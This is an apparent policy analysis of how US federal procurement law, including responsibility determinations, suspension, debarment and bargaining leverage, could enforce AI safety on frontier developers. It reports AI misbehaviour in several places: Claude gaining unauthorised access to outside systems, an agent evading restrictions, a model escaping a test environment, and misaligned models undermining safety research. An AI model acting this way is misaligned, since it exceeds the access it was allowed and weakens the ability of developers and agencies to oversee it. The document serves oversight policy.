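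The officer could also question how much these steps prove. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. This search was unusually extensive, but it relied partly on the model under investigation. Removing web access from tests also does not make an agent safer for a customer who buys it to use the web.

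### The cost of being candid

The officer would know about these incidents mainly because Anthropic looked for them and published what it found. A rival that had never searched its transcripts might appear to have a better record. If officers refused contracts because of voluntary reports, developers would have a reason to search less, publish less, or describe incidents more vaguely. Anthropic already withheld some details and the names of the affected organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

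If contracting officers ignored disclosed incidents, a company could avoid the consequences of poor controls by publishing a report about them. It would be fairer to ask every bidder what records it searched, what serious incidents it found, whom it told, and what it changed. Under the FAR, an officer may find a company nonresponsible if it fails to provide requested information. A developer that had never looked would have to admit it, and one that knowingly lied could face liability under the False Claims Act. The officer could give credit for prompt disclosure while still judging whether the fix was adequate.

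### When refusals become an unlawful exclusion

A responsibility determination applies to one award. An agency that wants to keep a company out of future contracts has to use suspension or debarment, which give the company notice and a chance to respond. Courts call it de facto debarment when officials exclude a company by repeatedly refusing it contracts without that process.

The leading case is *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980). After auditors questioned the integrity of a company that supplied milk to American military bases, contracting officers refused to give it more work. The company learned of the accusations only after it had lost the contracts. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC held that when the government effectively bars a company from its work by questioning its honesty, it must first tell the company of the charges and give it some opportunity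 to respond, though not necessarily a full trial-type hearing.

One refusal is rarely enough to prove de facto debarment. In *TLT Construction Corp. v. United States* (2001), the Court of Federal Claims looked for a systematic effort to reject all of a company's offers, which the company could prove through an agency's statements or conduct. Several contracting officers may lawfully reject the same company if each considers current evidence and the needs of the particular contract.

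The agency in the Anthropic example could therefore refuse the web agent and still buy the chatbot. If the agency's leaders told all their officers to reject every Claude product because of the October report, without hearing from Anthropic, the company would have a strong claim. Anthropic's constitutional argument would be weaker if the agency criticised only the company's technical controls, because *Old Dominion* concerned accusations of dishonesty. Anthropic could still argue that the agency had bypassed the FAR's debarment procedure.

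The database rules make it less likely that one agency's refusal over AI safety will lead other agencies to refuse. Officers must post a refusal in FAPIIS within three working days if it is based on the company's performance or integrity record and the contract exceeds the simplified acquisition threshold. The rule does not cover a refusal based only on inadequate operational controls, so other agencies might never learn of it. Defence officers, however, must send a copy of every refusal to the relevant debarring official.

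### Who can judge AI safety?

Contracting officers specialize in buying. They can readily check whether a company has enough money or delivered its last order on time, but few are likely to have the expertise to judge whether a developer tested a model thoroughly or whether a new monitoring system would catch an agent that evades restrictions. Their mistakes would be hard to correct because review bodies would defer to their decisions.

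Robbins and Nguyen argue that officers focused on individual programmes may also lack the perspective to encourage meaningful change in large companies. They prefer dedicated debarment offices, which can look at a contractor's conduct across government. Such offices would make decisions more consistent but wouldn't necessarily improve technical judgement. The Department of War's debarring officials are senior legal officials in the Army, Navy and Air Force, and there is no reason to expect them to know more about model testing than a contracting officer does.

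The military handles a similar problem with aircraft parts by separating the technical decision from the purchase. If a part's failure could destroy an aircraft, officials may buy it only from a source that the engineering authority responsible for that part has approved. The contracting officer confirms the approval and does not have to evaluate the engineering.

An agency could try something similar for AI through a qualification requirement, which is a test or other demonstration of quality that a supplier must complete before an award. The overhaul kept this tool, which is based in statute. The agency would have to justify the requirement, state the standard and give companies a chance to meet it. It would also need a technical body to run or check the tests, and the FAR does not create one for AI. Approvals would have to keep up with changes to the product. An aircraft part can stay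 the same for years, but a developer may replace its model several times during one contract.

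## How does debarment work, and is it used against large suppliers?

Debarment keeps a developer out of new contracts across the executive branch, usually for up to three years, whereas a contracting officer's refusal affects only one contract. Kara Sacilotto of the law firm Wiley writes on Mondaq that one federal court called exclusion a "death knell" for a contractor. Officials exclude mostly individuals and small firms. The best-known large suppliers they have excluded could win contracts again within two years, after agreeing to reforms.

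### Protection rather than punishment

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4* (2026) lets officials exclude a company only "for the Government's protection and not for purposes of punishment". They must decide whether the company is presently responsible, meaning whether the government can trust it with business now. The company's later actions can therefore matter as much as the misconduct. A developer that faked a test two years ago may stay eligible if it has dismissed the people who faked it and now lets the agency inspect its test logs.

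The regulation does not define present responsibility. One commenter asked for a definition during a rulemaking that aligned the FAR's exclusion rules more closely with those for grants. The agencies replied that OMB had considered this in 1987 and decided a definition was unnecessary (Federal Register, 2025). Their final rule took effect on 17 January 2025 and replaced the word "sanctions" with "remedies" in the statement of policy. The later FAR overhaul made only minimal changes to subpart 9.4, according to Sacilotto.

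Debarment's protective purpose limits what it can do for AI safety. A fine can deter other companies even if the offender has already reformed, but the rules don't allow an official to debar a reformed developer as a warning to others.

### From referral to decision

Suppose a contract with a civilian agency requires a developer to test each new version of a chatbot for its ability to help with cyberattacks before the agency's staff use that version. In June 2027 the developer skips the test to meet a launch date, and a vice-president sends the agency an old test report with a new date. In September an engineer reports this to the agency's inspector general.

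The inspector general would refer the case to the agency's suspending and debarring official. Contracting officers also make referrals, and under the *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 9 they must notify the official if a bidder reports an indictment, conviction or civil judgment covered by its certification. If several agencies have an interest in the case, the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee settles which one leads. Law360's *How Gov't Use Of Suspension And Debarment Has Evolved* explains that the lead agency is most often the company's largest federal customer, which might not be the agency that received the false report.

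The official can start with a pre-notice letter, which raises the matter with the company without excluding it. The January 2025 rule formally recognised these letters, but officials do not have to send one.

The official can protect the government sooner by suspending the supplier, which takes effect immediately. A suspension requires a need for immediate action and "adequate evidence" of misconduct, a lower standard of proof than the one for debarment. It can last until an investigation or court case ends. If no legal proceedings have begun after 12 months, it must end unless prosecutors ask for an extension of up to six months.

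The official can also propose debarment. The proposal stops new awards as soon as the official issues the notice, before the company has replied. Under the grant rules, a proposal does not stop new awards. Most of the five commenters on the January 2025 rule wanted the FAR to follow the grant rules, because an official who needs to act immediately can already use suspension. The agencies refused, arguing that contracts and grants have different purposes and sometimes different risks, and that officials were not overusing proposed debarment. Sacilotto considers it debatable whether those reasons justify the difference.

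The developer then has 30 days to respond, and it must identify specific facts that contradict the notice, not just issue a general denial. If it produced logs as evidence that it had run the test, and no court had already settled the matter, the agency would have to hold a hearing where the developer could present witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses. In a suspension case, the agency can deny that hearing if the Justice Department or other prosecutors advise that it would harm related legal proceedings.

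To debar the developer without a conviction or civil judgment, the official needs a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the misconduct more likely happened than not. The burden then shifts to the developer, which must show that it is presently responsible and that debarment is unnecessary. The official should consider 17 factors, including whether the company:

- had effective internal controls before the government began investigating
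- reported the misconduct promptly
- investigated it fully and shared the results
- disciplined the people responsible
- has managers who accept how serious it was

A vice-president's involvement would count against the developer. The official can also weigh potential harm, which suits AI cases. Even if the agency lost nothing by using the untested chatbot, the official could consider the attacks the chatbot might have assisted.

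If the facts are not in dispute, the official normally has 45 days to decide after the record closes. The length of a debarment should reflect the seriousness of the cause and account for any earlier suspension. The official cannot extend a debarment based only on the original facts, but can shorten it, for instance after a genuine change of management.

### Which cause covers a skipped and concealed test?

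An official may exclude a company only for a cause listed in the FAR. None mentions AI, but several could apply to the example:

| Cause | What the official needs | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction or civil judgment for fraud, false statements or another offence that shows a lack of business integrity | An outcome in court | Well, but only after a case that could take years |
| Suspected fraud, false statements or a similar offence (suspension only) | Adequate evidence | Well, if the engineer can supply the original report and the test logs |
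| Serious breach of a government contract (debarment only) | A preponderance of the evidence, for example of a wilful failure to perform | Very well, because the contract required the test and the developer chose to skip it |
| Knowing failure to disclose certain violations | Proof that a senior manager knew of credible evidence and did not report it in time | Well, if the developer billed the agency on the strength of the false report |
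| Any other cause serious enough to affect present responsibility | Adequate evidence for suspension, or a preponderance for debarment | Well, because the developer deceived its customer about safety |

Without waiting for a court, the official could suspend the developer over the false report and later propose debarment for both the report and the breach. The FAR's definition of a civil judgment also includes some settlements. A False Claims Act settlement might therefore qualify, but the developer would argue that a settlement without an admission of liability does not.

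This case is much easier than most AI safety cases because the developer hid the fact that it had skipped the test. If it had told the agency it was skipping the test, and the agency had accepted the chatbot anyway, the official would struggle to call the breach serious enough for debarment. If the developer's staff had tested the wrong version by mistake, a poor performance rating would be more appropriate.

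The case would also be harder if the developer had promised the test only in its published safety framework. Skipping the test would not breach a government contract, so the official would probably have to rely on the catch-all cause and explain why a broken public promise affects the company's reliability as a supplier. If the company had lied to the agency about the framework, the official could cite that lie as the reason. Poor containment of an unreleased model would be even harder to connect to present responsibility if it involved no crime or deception.

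### What would a named cause for AI safety change?

The FAR Council could add a cause for debarment such as "knowing failure to carry out an AI safety test required by contract or statute, or knowing concealment of its result". The debarring official would no longer have to argue that a skipped test was as serious as the other listed causes. Developers would also know in advance that one deliberate omission could put all their federal business at risk. If the Council added the cause to the suspension list as well, an official could suspend a developer on adequate evidence of the omission, even without suspecting fraud.

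The change would be bigger if Congress required frontier developers to test all their models. The FAR could then list violations of that law as a cause for debarment, including violations involving models the government never bought. It already does something similar for immigration law. An official may debar a company after the Secretary of Homeland Security or the Attorney General determines that it is violating the rules on employing immigrants. The company cannot contest that determination in the debarment proceeding. The debarment lasts a year, and the official can renew it for as long as the violation continues.

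The same design would suit AI. A technical agency could decide whether a developer had met the testing requirement, and the debarring official could decide whether the government needed protection. Yearly renewal would also give the developer a reason to fix the problem quickly. But the technical agency would need its own fair procedure, since a mistaken finding could shut a company out of all new federal business.

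Even with a named cause, the official would have to consider the mitigating factors and could decide not to exclude the developer because it had reformed.

Presidents can also use new debarment causes for purposes that have little to do with safety. The FAR Council added one in 2026 for breaches of the diversity clause. *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (Wakeman, 2026) describes a November executive order that lets agencies suspend or debar companies that do not comply. An administration that wanted fewer safeguards could use debarment the same way against developers that refused to remove them.

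### How far does an exclusion reach?

One agency's decision to exclude a company applies throughout the executive branch. A company excluded from contracts is also excluded from federal grants and similar assistance, and vice versa. The exclusion covers every division of the company unless the official limits it to particular divisions or products. Officials can extend it to affiliates, which are companies under common control, if they name them and give them a chance to respond.

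These rules would affect frontier developers differently. Google sells the government cloud computing and office software as well as its own models, so a full exclusion would threaten far more of its revenue and disrupt far more agencies than one limited to AI models. A developer that sells only models has less federal business to lose. Its investors would not count as affiliates unless they controlled it or shared a controlling owner with it.

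Debarment can also apply to a developer that has never signed a federal contract. The FAR's definition of a contractor includes any company that might reasonably be expected to receive a subcontract. An official could therefore debar a developer that sells only through a reseller.

The exclusion may do little to stop those sales, though. A prime contractor generally cannot give an excluded company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason, but this rule exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items, which are products that a company sells widely to the public and offers to the government unmodified. A standard software licence could qualify. A chatbot subscription is less clear because it may be a service rather than an item. If the exemption applied, a reseller could lawfully keep supplying the debarred developer's ordinary chatbot, although an agency could choose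 not to buy it.

Agencies may also continue existing contracts after an exclusion unless the agency head directs otherwise. An agency with a two-year licence could use the chatbot until the licence expired, but could not exercise an option for a third year or place a new order under a GSA schedule contract.

An agency head can waive even those limits by stating a compelling reason in writing. The Defense Department's supplement has long given examples of such reasons, including that only the excluded company can provide the product or that national defence requires continued business with it. A department that had built its work around one frontier model could probably make either argument.

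Subpart 9.4 also does not cover "other transactions", because they lie outside the FAR. The grant rules may still prevent such an award to an excluded company, because they define the transactions they cover broadly. A department that wanted to enforce an exclusion consistently would do better to write it into its own policy on other transactions.

### Agreements instead of exclusion

Many cases end in an administrative agreement, a settlement in which the company accepts conditions to keep or regain its eligibility for awards. The company might dismiss managers, strengthen its internal controls, pay for an outside monitor and report regularly to the agency. The January 2025 rule also amended the FAR to include voluntary exclusion, in which a company agrees to stay out of federal business for a set period.

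An administrative agreement could impose company-wide practices that a contract clause cannot easily require. In the example, the official might agree to lift the exclusion if the developer had an outside evaluator check its tests of every new model for three years. Having accepted that condition voluntarily, the developer would have little basis for arguing later that the president lacked the power to impose it. Agencies must post these agreements in FAPIIS, the contractor integrity database, so other buyers could see what the company had promised. But the official first needs a credible case for exclusion and cannot use the process just because a developer's ordinary practices seem weak.

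The duty to disclose encourages companies to report problems before an official finds them. Until three years after the final payment on a contract, a senior manager who knows of credible evidence of fraud, bribery or certain related federal crimes, a False Claims Act violation or a significant overpayment must make sure the company reports it in time. Otherwise the company risks exclusion for not reporting, whereas prompt disclosure counts in its favour. The duty does not cover dangerous behaviour by a model, so a developer whose model broke out of a test environment would have to report it under this rule only if the incident also involved one of the listed violations.

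Agencies have used alternatives to exclusion more over time. Crowell & Moring's *The State of the Union, Suspension and Debarment Edition* (2016) reports that exclusions fell slightly in fiscal 2015, while administrative agreements rose by 25% and show-cause letters, which ask a company why the agency should not exclude it, rose by 30%. In fiscal 2021 the number of agreements tripled, according to Law360, and pre-notice letters rose by 56% between fiscal 2020 and 2022. The government's interagency committee gave competition and American jobs as reasons for such alternatives and called them especially important during the pandemic. Both reasons favour large employers and companies with few rivals.

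### How often do agencies exclude companies?

Robbins and Nguyen counted 258 exclusions in fiscal 2025 at selected agencies active in contracting. That was 38% below the 415 in fiscal 2024 and the lowest figure in their ten-year series. They called the level "shockingly low" and suggested several possible reasons, including cuts to federal staff and better conduct by contractors. Officials' growing use of talks before exclusion probably also contributed. But total actions at Homeland Security, which they left out of the main count, had risen slightly since fiscal 2023.

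Small firms made up most of the excluded US companies in Robbins and Nguyen's analysis. They generally treated a company as small if it had fewer than 100 employees or annual revenue below $10 million, and they acknowledge that this took some judgement. Figures in the Federal Register, which are based on official size categories, are less lopsided. In fiscal 2023, 241 of the 392 excluded companies with an active registration for federal awards were small, or 61%. The other 151 were not necessarily very large, since a company can exceed the official limit for a small business and still be much smaller than Boeing.

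These figures do not prove that officials favour large companies. Most federal contractors are small, so small firms would account for most exclusions even if officials treated all firms alike. A fair comparison would require knowing how many large and small companies committed similar misconduct, which nobody records.

The official figures are much higher. The law firm Bradley (2021) reports that the interagency committee counted 3,358 actions in fiscal 2019: 722 suspensions, 1,437 proposed debarments and 1,199 debarments. Bradley (2022) gives figures totaling 2,988 for fiscal 2020. The committee covers the whole government and counts each step separately. If an agency suspends a company, proposes to debar it and then debars it in the same year, the committee records three actions, while Robbins and Nguyen record one excluded company. The committee's totals measure how much work agencies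 did but can't show how many companies lost access to contracts.

*Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension and Debarment in Federal Contracting* (McAdams, Elling and colleagues, 2026) takes a different view, describing exclusion as more prevalent under the Trump administration. It cites the Small Business Administration's suspension of nearly 7,000 Minnesota borrowers at the end of 2025 and more than 1,000 firms in its 8(a) business development programme in January 2026. These may have been suspensions from the agency's own programmes rather than exclusions from all federal contracts. Even so, they show that an administration can act quickly against thousands of small businesses when it makes that a priority.

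### What happened to Boeing, IBM and BP?

On 24 July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units that worked on rocket launches, because Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents while the two companies were competing for launch contracts. The Air Force also took away seven of Boeing's launches, worth about $1 billion. During the suspension it used waivers to keep buying some launches from the suspended units. The rest of Boeing remained eligible and won about $17 billion of Pentagon contracts in fiscal 2004. The Air Force lifted the suspension in March 2005, after about 20 months, when Boeing agreed to pay $1.9 million towards the government's costs, strengthen its ethics programme and accept outside monitoring.

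IBM's exclusion was far shorter, at eight days. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended the whole company on 27 March 2008 over possible misconduct in a bid for an EPA contract, and lifted the suspension on 4 April under an agreement that allowed the investigation to continue. IBM's contracts elsewhere in government continued throughout, and the suspension had little time to affect its revenue.

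BP's case is much closer to AI safety because it began with an industrial accident. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. BP agreed in November 2012 to plead guilty to manslaughter, obstruction of Congress and environmental crimes. Two weeks later the EPA suspended the company and several affiliates, citing a "lack of business integrity". BP was a major fuel supplier to the US military. It kept its existing federal contracts but could not obtain new ones, or new leases to drill in the Gulf of Mexico.

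BP sued in August 2013, with support from the British government. The two sides settled on 13 March 2014, after more than 15 months of exclusion. The agreement ran for five years and covered ethics, corporate governance and the safety of BP's operations, with an independent auditor to check compliance. BP bid for new Gulf leases the following week.

The government had not hired BP to drill the well, yet the EPA used the company's eligibility for federal business to obtain commitments about how it drilled. An agreement with a frontier developer could similarly cover models that no agency uses. But the EPA had an unusually strong case. BP had admitted to serious crimes, and the Clean Water Act separately barred contracts at the facility responsible for the violation until the EPA certified that BP had corrected the problem. BP also wanted the drilling leases, which were valuable to its main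 business. A developer that contained its models poorly might have broken no criminal law, and might need nothing comparable from the government.

### Are some suppliers too big to debar?

Critics argue that the government depends too heavily on some suppliers to exclude them for long. The Boeing case supports this view, since the Air Force suspended only three of the company's units and then waived the suspension when the service needed launches. IBM's exclusion ended too soon to have disrupted most agencies. A small company with one federal customer could go bankrupt while replying to a notice, but a large one can keep working on its existing contracts and hire lawyers to negotiate.

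Defenders reply that counting exclusions misses most of debarment's effect. Robbins and Nguyen report that companies often try to avoid exclusion by describing improvements in their ethics programmes to debarment offices. On this view a settlement is a success, because the government keeps its supplier and the supplier reforms. A three-year debarment might protect the government less than a settlement if it left an agency with a worse product and gave the company no reason to accept a monitor.

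The defenders have good evidence that the threat of debarment produces promises. Boeing and BP both regained their eligibility by accepting conditions they had not adopted on their own. There is much less evidence that such promises change conduct for long. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about the 737 MAX, a passenger jet involved in two fatal crashes. That misconduct occurred in a different part of the company, years after the launch suspension, so it does not prove that the earlier reforms failed. But it suggests that an ethics agreement over one scandal may do little to prevent another.

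The threat of exclusion also weakens if companies stop believing that officials will carry it out. In BP's case it was credible because the EPA excluded the company for more than a year. Robbins and Nguyen also warn that as officials settle more cases informally, they will find it harder to explain why others required immediate exclusion.

A threat to debar a frontier developer would be credible only if agencies could work without its model for months. An official could make the threat more credible by excluding only the developer's AI products, or by delaying the exclusion while agencies prepared to switch. The pre-notice letter helps because agencies can look for an alternative while the official and the developer negotiate.

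Developers also need to believe that reform will restore their eligibility. That is harder to believe if the White House appears to have already decided the case, because the debarring official is either the agency head or someone the head appoints. Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension and debarment system* (2026) quotes Robbins on this problem: "It gets complicated when the president weighs in with an apparent conclusion". A developer would then have less reason to spend on reforms and more reason to sue, and the president's statement could help it argue that the official had not decided the case independently.

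## When does the government have too little leverage over a developer?

A developer can respond to a federal safety condition by giving up its federal business. Whether it does so depends on what it would lose, how burdensome the condition is, and whether it believes agencies would stop using its model. The government is probably a very small customer for the largest developers, so it can expect them to accept easy conditions, such as sharing test results, and to refuse burdensome ones, such as delaying a release.

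### A simple bargaining model

Suppose the government tells a developer to accept a safety condition or lose all its federal business for three years. The developer does better by accepting if:

**federal profit at stake + profit lost on other business > cost of complying across the company**

The model uses profit because a company that loses a customer no longer pays to serve it. The second term covers private customers who leave because of the exclusion.

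The developer also has to believe the threat. An agency has reason to carry it out only if:

**gain from enforcing the condition > loss from going without the model**

The numbers in the next two examples are illustrative. Suppose the developer earns a 25% profit on federal sales of $400 million a year. A three-year exclusion would cost it $300 million in federal profit and another $150 million in profit from private customers, for a total of $450 million.

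| Condition | Illustrative cost over three years | Developer's better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Give agencies the results of tests it already runs | $15 million | Accept |
| Let an outside evaluator test every new model before release | $120 million | Accept |
| Delay every major release by a month for more testing | $2 billion | Refuse |

If the developer sees only a one-in-five chance that the government will follow through, its expected loss falls to $90 million. It would still share its test results but would refuse the outside evaluator.

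On the agency's side, suppose 50,000 employees each save an hour a week with the developer's chatbot, and the agency values that hour at $60. The chatbot is then worth $3 million a week. The agency's loss over the first 26 weeks depends on whether it has a substitute:

| | No substitute for 26 weeks | Substitute after 4 weeks, 90% as useful |
|---|---|---|
| Lost staff time | $78 million | $18.6 million |
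| Cost of moving to another product | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total loss | $83 million | $23.6 million |
| Is the threat credible if enforcement is worth $40 million? | No | Yes |

The value of enforcement is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. An agency benefits directly from a safer chatbot, but if a developer improves its containment of unreleased models, most of the benefit goes to people outside the agency. An official who considers only the agency's interests will therefore put a low value on enforcing a containment requirement, even if the public would gain a great deal. The White House or Congress has more reason to insist on enforcement than any single department.

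### How much does federal business matter to developers?

Anthropic's revenue reportedly reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026). Its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), $10 billion more than a month earlier (TMTPost, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*, 2026).

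Comparable figures for its main rivals are older or less specific. OpenAI's finance chief said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, and it is probably much higher now. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025 but has generally not reported sales of its Gemini models separately.

None of the three appears to publish its federal sales, but Defense Department contracts give a sense of their scale. In mid-2025 the department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, though it committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing. Even the full $200 million is less than Anthropic earns in a day at its October rate.

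GSA estimates that its discounted AI agreements have saved the government about $1.4 billion. If agencies had paid all of that to Anthropic in one year, it would have equalled 1.7% of the company's run-rate revenue. The true share would be lower, because the savings cover several suppliers and agencies would surely have bought less at full price.

Federal business is therefore probably no more than a few percent of revenue for the largest developers. The share could be higher, because these figures leave out some classified work and models that agencies buy through cloud platforms or inside other products. By contrast, Lockheed Martin, a traditional defence contractor, gets about 70% of its sales from the US government, so losing its eligibility for federal contracts would threaten the whole company.

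A delay to a new model could easily cost a developer more than its federal business is worth. If a one-month delay had pushed back all of Anthropic's October growth by a month, the company would have lost about $830 million in revenue, more than four times the Pentagon ceiling. This is a high estimate, since much of the growth would have come from existing models. A testing requirement that cost $20 million a year would take 0.025% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue, and the company might accept it to keep even a small amount of federal business.

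The government could have more leverage over a smaller developer that specialises in government work, which might accept a burdensome condition because it had few other customers. But the government would then be influencing a company that trained less capable models.

### From one-dollar licences to paying for use

In August 2025, GSA agreed to nominal prices for three of the best-known chatbots under OneGov, a programme that negotiates standard prices and terms for the whole government. The prices were so low that agencies' payments gave the developers almost nothing to lose:

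| Developer | 2025 offer | What followed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage for 27 months from October, with no minimum purchase |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | An extension to 31 October, then 40% off usage with no minimum purchase |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Another extension in November |

GSA described OpenAI's new agreement as the first in the next phase of its AI strategy. Anthropic's one-dollar offer ran for an extra month (Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*) before GSA announced a replacement (Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google extended its deal again after the $0.47 offer expired in mid-November (Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

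A developer that sells its chatbot to an agency for a dollar would save money in the short term if the agency stopped using it. But the developer may be hoping for profitable sales once employees come to rely on the product. The federal profit at stake in the model should therefore include expected future profits as well as those from the current contract.

Under the new agreements, agencies pay for what they use, so current profits matter again. But the discounts still weaken the government's position on safety, because they reduce the profit a developer would lose by walking away. If an agency's usage would cost $10 million at the normal price and the developer spends $4 million providing it, the developer earns $6 million at full price, $2 million with a 40% discount and $1 million with a 50% discount.

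GSA used its bargaining power mainly to get lower prices and better data terms. It announced that OpenAI's agreement included training and GSA's AI terms for protecting government data, but announced no commitments on how OpenAI tests or contains its models. An agency that wanted such commitments might have to accept a smaller discount.

### Can agencies do without a model?

The discounted agreements have given about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools, according to GSA, though far fewer may use them regularly. Employees may have saved prompts, projects and working habits that they don't want to rebuild, even if they could easily learn another chatbot.

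FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports a warning from Jessica Tillipman, the procurement specialist who proposed an earlier change to GSA's AI clause, that the low prices have created "behavioral lock-in" even where no technical barrier stops an agency from changing products. Before the offers expired, she argued that agencies should secure better terms while they could still walk away: "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." She also cited the FAR's warning about suppliers that bid below cost to win business and then recover the money later.

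The new agreements partly address her concern. They have no minimum purchase, so an agency can move its work to another developer without paying for capacity it no longer needs. Employees' habits would still make switching harder. In a Thomson Reuters survey cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. If an agency banned a popular chatbot, some employees might keep using it through personal accounts, so the developer would keep some of its users and the agency would lose control over its data.

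For drafting and summarising, agencies have at least three good choices in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so a threat to drop one is fairly credible. Replacing an AI agent is harder. An agency that has connected an agent to its databases and tested it on thousands of cases has to repeat much of that work with the new model. On classified networks, the agency may also have to wait for security officials to approve a replacement.

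The number of substitute suppliers also depends on the condition the agency sets. If every frontier developer refuses the condition, the agency cannot get it met by switching suppliers. If one developer accepts, the others risk losing business to that company by refusing. The government therefore has much more leverage when it asks for a practice that at least one good supplier already follows.

The government also has less leverage when its agencies act separately. In October 2026, GSA expanded its agreement for Claude while the Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. A developer in that position can reasonably doubt that the whole government would stop buying from it.

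Agencies would have more leverage if they pooled their purchases. A department that spends $5 million a year on a model can threaten very little alone, but a shared GSA agreement could put every agency's spending at stake. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing service, said at a webinar covered by FedScoop that the government loses leverage over prices and terms when resellers negotiate separately with each agency. GSA also wants to turn its short-term OneGov deals into longer programmes, according to MeriTalk. Longer agreements would give developers more future business to protect, but they could also make agencies more dependent on those developers unless the agencies kept the right to leave.

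### What can a reseller see and demand?

OpenAI's new agreement lets agencies buy directly, through resellers or on cloud marketplaces. When the developer is not the prime contractor, a safety duty binds it only if the duty is passed down to it by contract (known as "flow-down"), and contractors told GSA that they often cannot pass such duties on.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell commercial products to the government, gave the most detailed account in its comments on GSA's June draft. It reported that major model providers sell under standard terms that customers cannot negotiate, do not accept added government clauses, and do not sign a separate statement of compliance for each customer. A prime contractor that needs an added clause or a signed statement, it said, has "no contractual leverage".

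Contractors also have little information about the models they supply. The Coalition explained that a contractor can document its own prompts, the data sources it connected and the outputs it sampled. But only the developer has the details of the model's training, internal design and testing. A contractor may first learn that a model has changed from the developer's public release notes. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* warned that requiring prime contractors to verify such information independently would be impractical.

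Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, said in comments quoted by Will that it was "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to assume that a platform provider could answer for models it does not control.

These companies' account of the bargaining is plausible, although they had an interest in lighter duties and GSA softened several of them in the final clause. Suppose a reseller earns $2 million a year selling a frontier developer's chatbot. If the reseller refuses to sell it until the developer accepts a testing clause, the developer loses a tiny part of its revenue, while the reseller may have nothing to deliver to its customer.

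Large cloud companies have much more leverage because they sell developers' models and also supply the computing power that developers need. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for computing capacity and related infrastructure. A cloud company could use this leverage to demand test results or better security. But doing so would risk its own sales for the sake of a federal clause, so it might press only for what it needed to keep its government business.

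The Coalition asked GSA to let contractors rely on documents that developers already publish, such as security certifications, and to excuse a contractor that made reasonable efforts if the developer refused to cooperate. Excusing the contractor would be fair to resellers, but a developer could then avoid the duty by refusing, and neither company would face consequences.

Its other suggestion was much better for safety. GSA could negotiate terms with frontier developers itself and publish a list of companies that had accepted them. Contractors would choose from the list instead of each seeking the same promises. A developer that refused would lose access to all of those contractors, a far larger threat than any one reseller could make. GSA would need a direct promise from each developer, because a list based only on published documents would give it nothing to enforce.

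### Models that developers use only themselves

A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. An ordinary clause about the delivered product does not cover such a model.

A developer's internal use of its models can itself be risky. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's warning that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, could undermine this work or introduce weaknesses into future models. Such a weakness could eventually reach a federal customer through a later product.

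The government could cover internal models with a company-wide condition, but a developer would have more reason to refuse that than a condition covering only the chatbot it delivers. Limiting what models could do inside the company might slow the research behind all its future products. Complying would therefore cost the developer more, while its profit from federal contracts would stay the same.

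A reporting duty would be less of a burden because the developer would not have to wait for permission to continue. It could tell a technical agency which models it used internally, what tests they had passed and what serious incidents had occurred. The agency would still find it hard to check the report, because it would have no copies of the models to test.

### Open-weight models

The government has little leverage over the publisher of an open-weight model when an agency or contractor downloads the model and runs it on its own computers. The publisher has signed no federal contract and has no payment to lose. According to Will, Nvidia argued that GSA's earlier flow-down duties would in practice exclude publishers of open-weight models from government work.

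Open-weight models can also make the government less dependent on a few companies. In July 2026, more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter defending open-weight models, partly on the grounds that they help users avoid being tied to one provider. In the bargaining model, an agency loses less by dropping a developer that refuses a condition if a good open-weight substitute is available. But the publisher of that substitute may have promised no safety practices.

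A company-wide condition could still reach some American publishers of open-weight models through their other federal business. Google and OpenAI, for example, publish some open-weight models and sell the government access to closed ones. The government could require them to test every model before publishing it. Testing before publication would matter because a developer can correct or withdraw a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Federal policy does not currently seem to be moving toward such a requirement. Will reports that White House officials said in August they would review only closed models for security risks, though that could change as the technology advances.

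Chinese open-weight models are even harder to reach with a federal clause. The government could ban contractors from using them in federal work, and the ban might work well because contractors have federal business to lose. But it would give a Chinese developer with no federal sales little reason to test its models or improve their security. Agencies might also struggle to enforce the ban, because a company can retrain a downloaded model and offer it under a new name. The contractor would have to disclose where the model came from, and someone at the agency would need the skill to check.

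### Prototypes, free tools and card purchases

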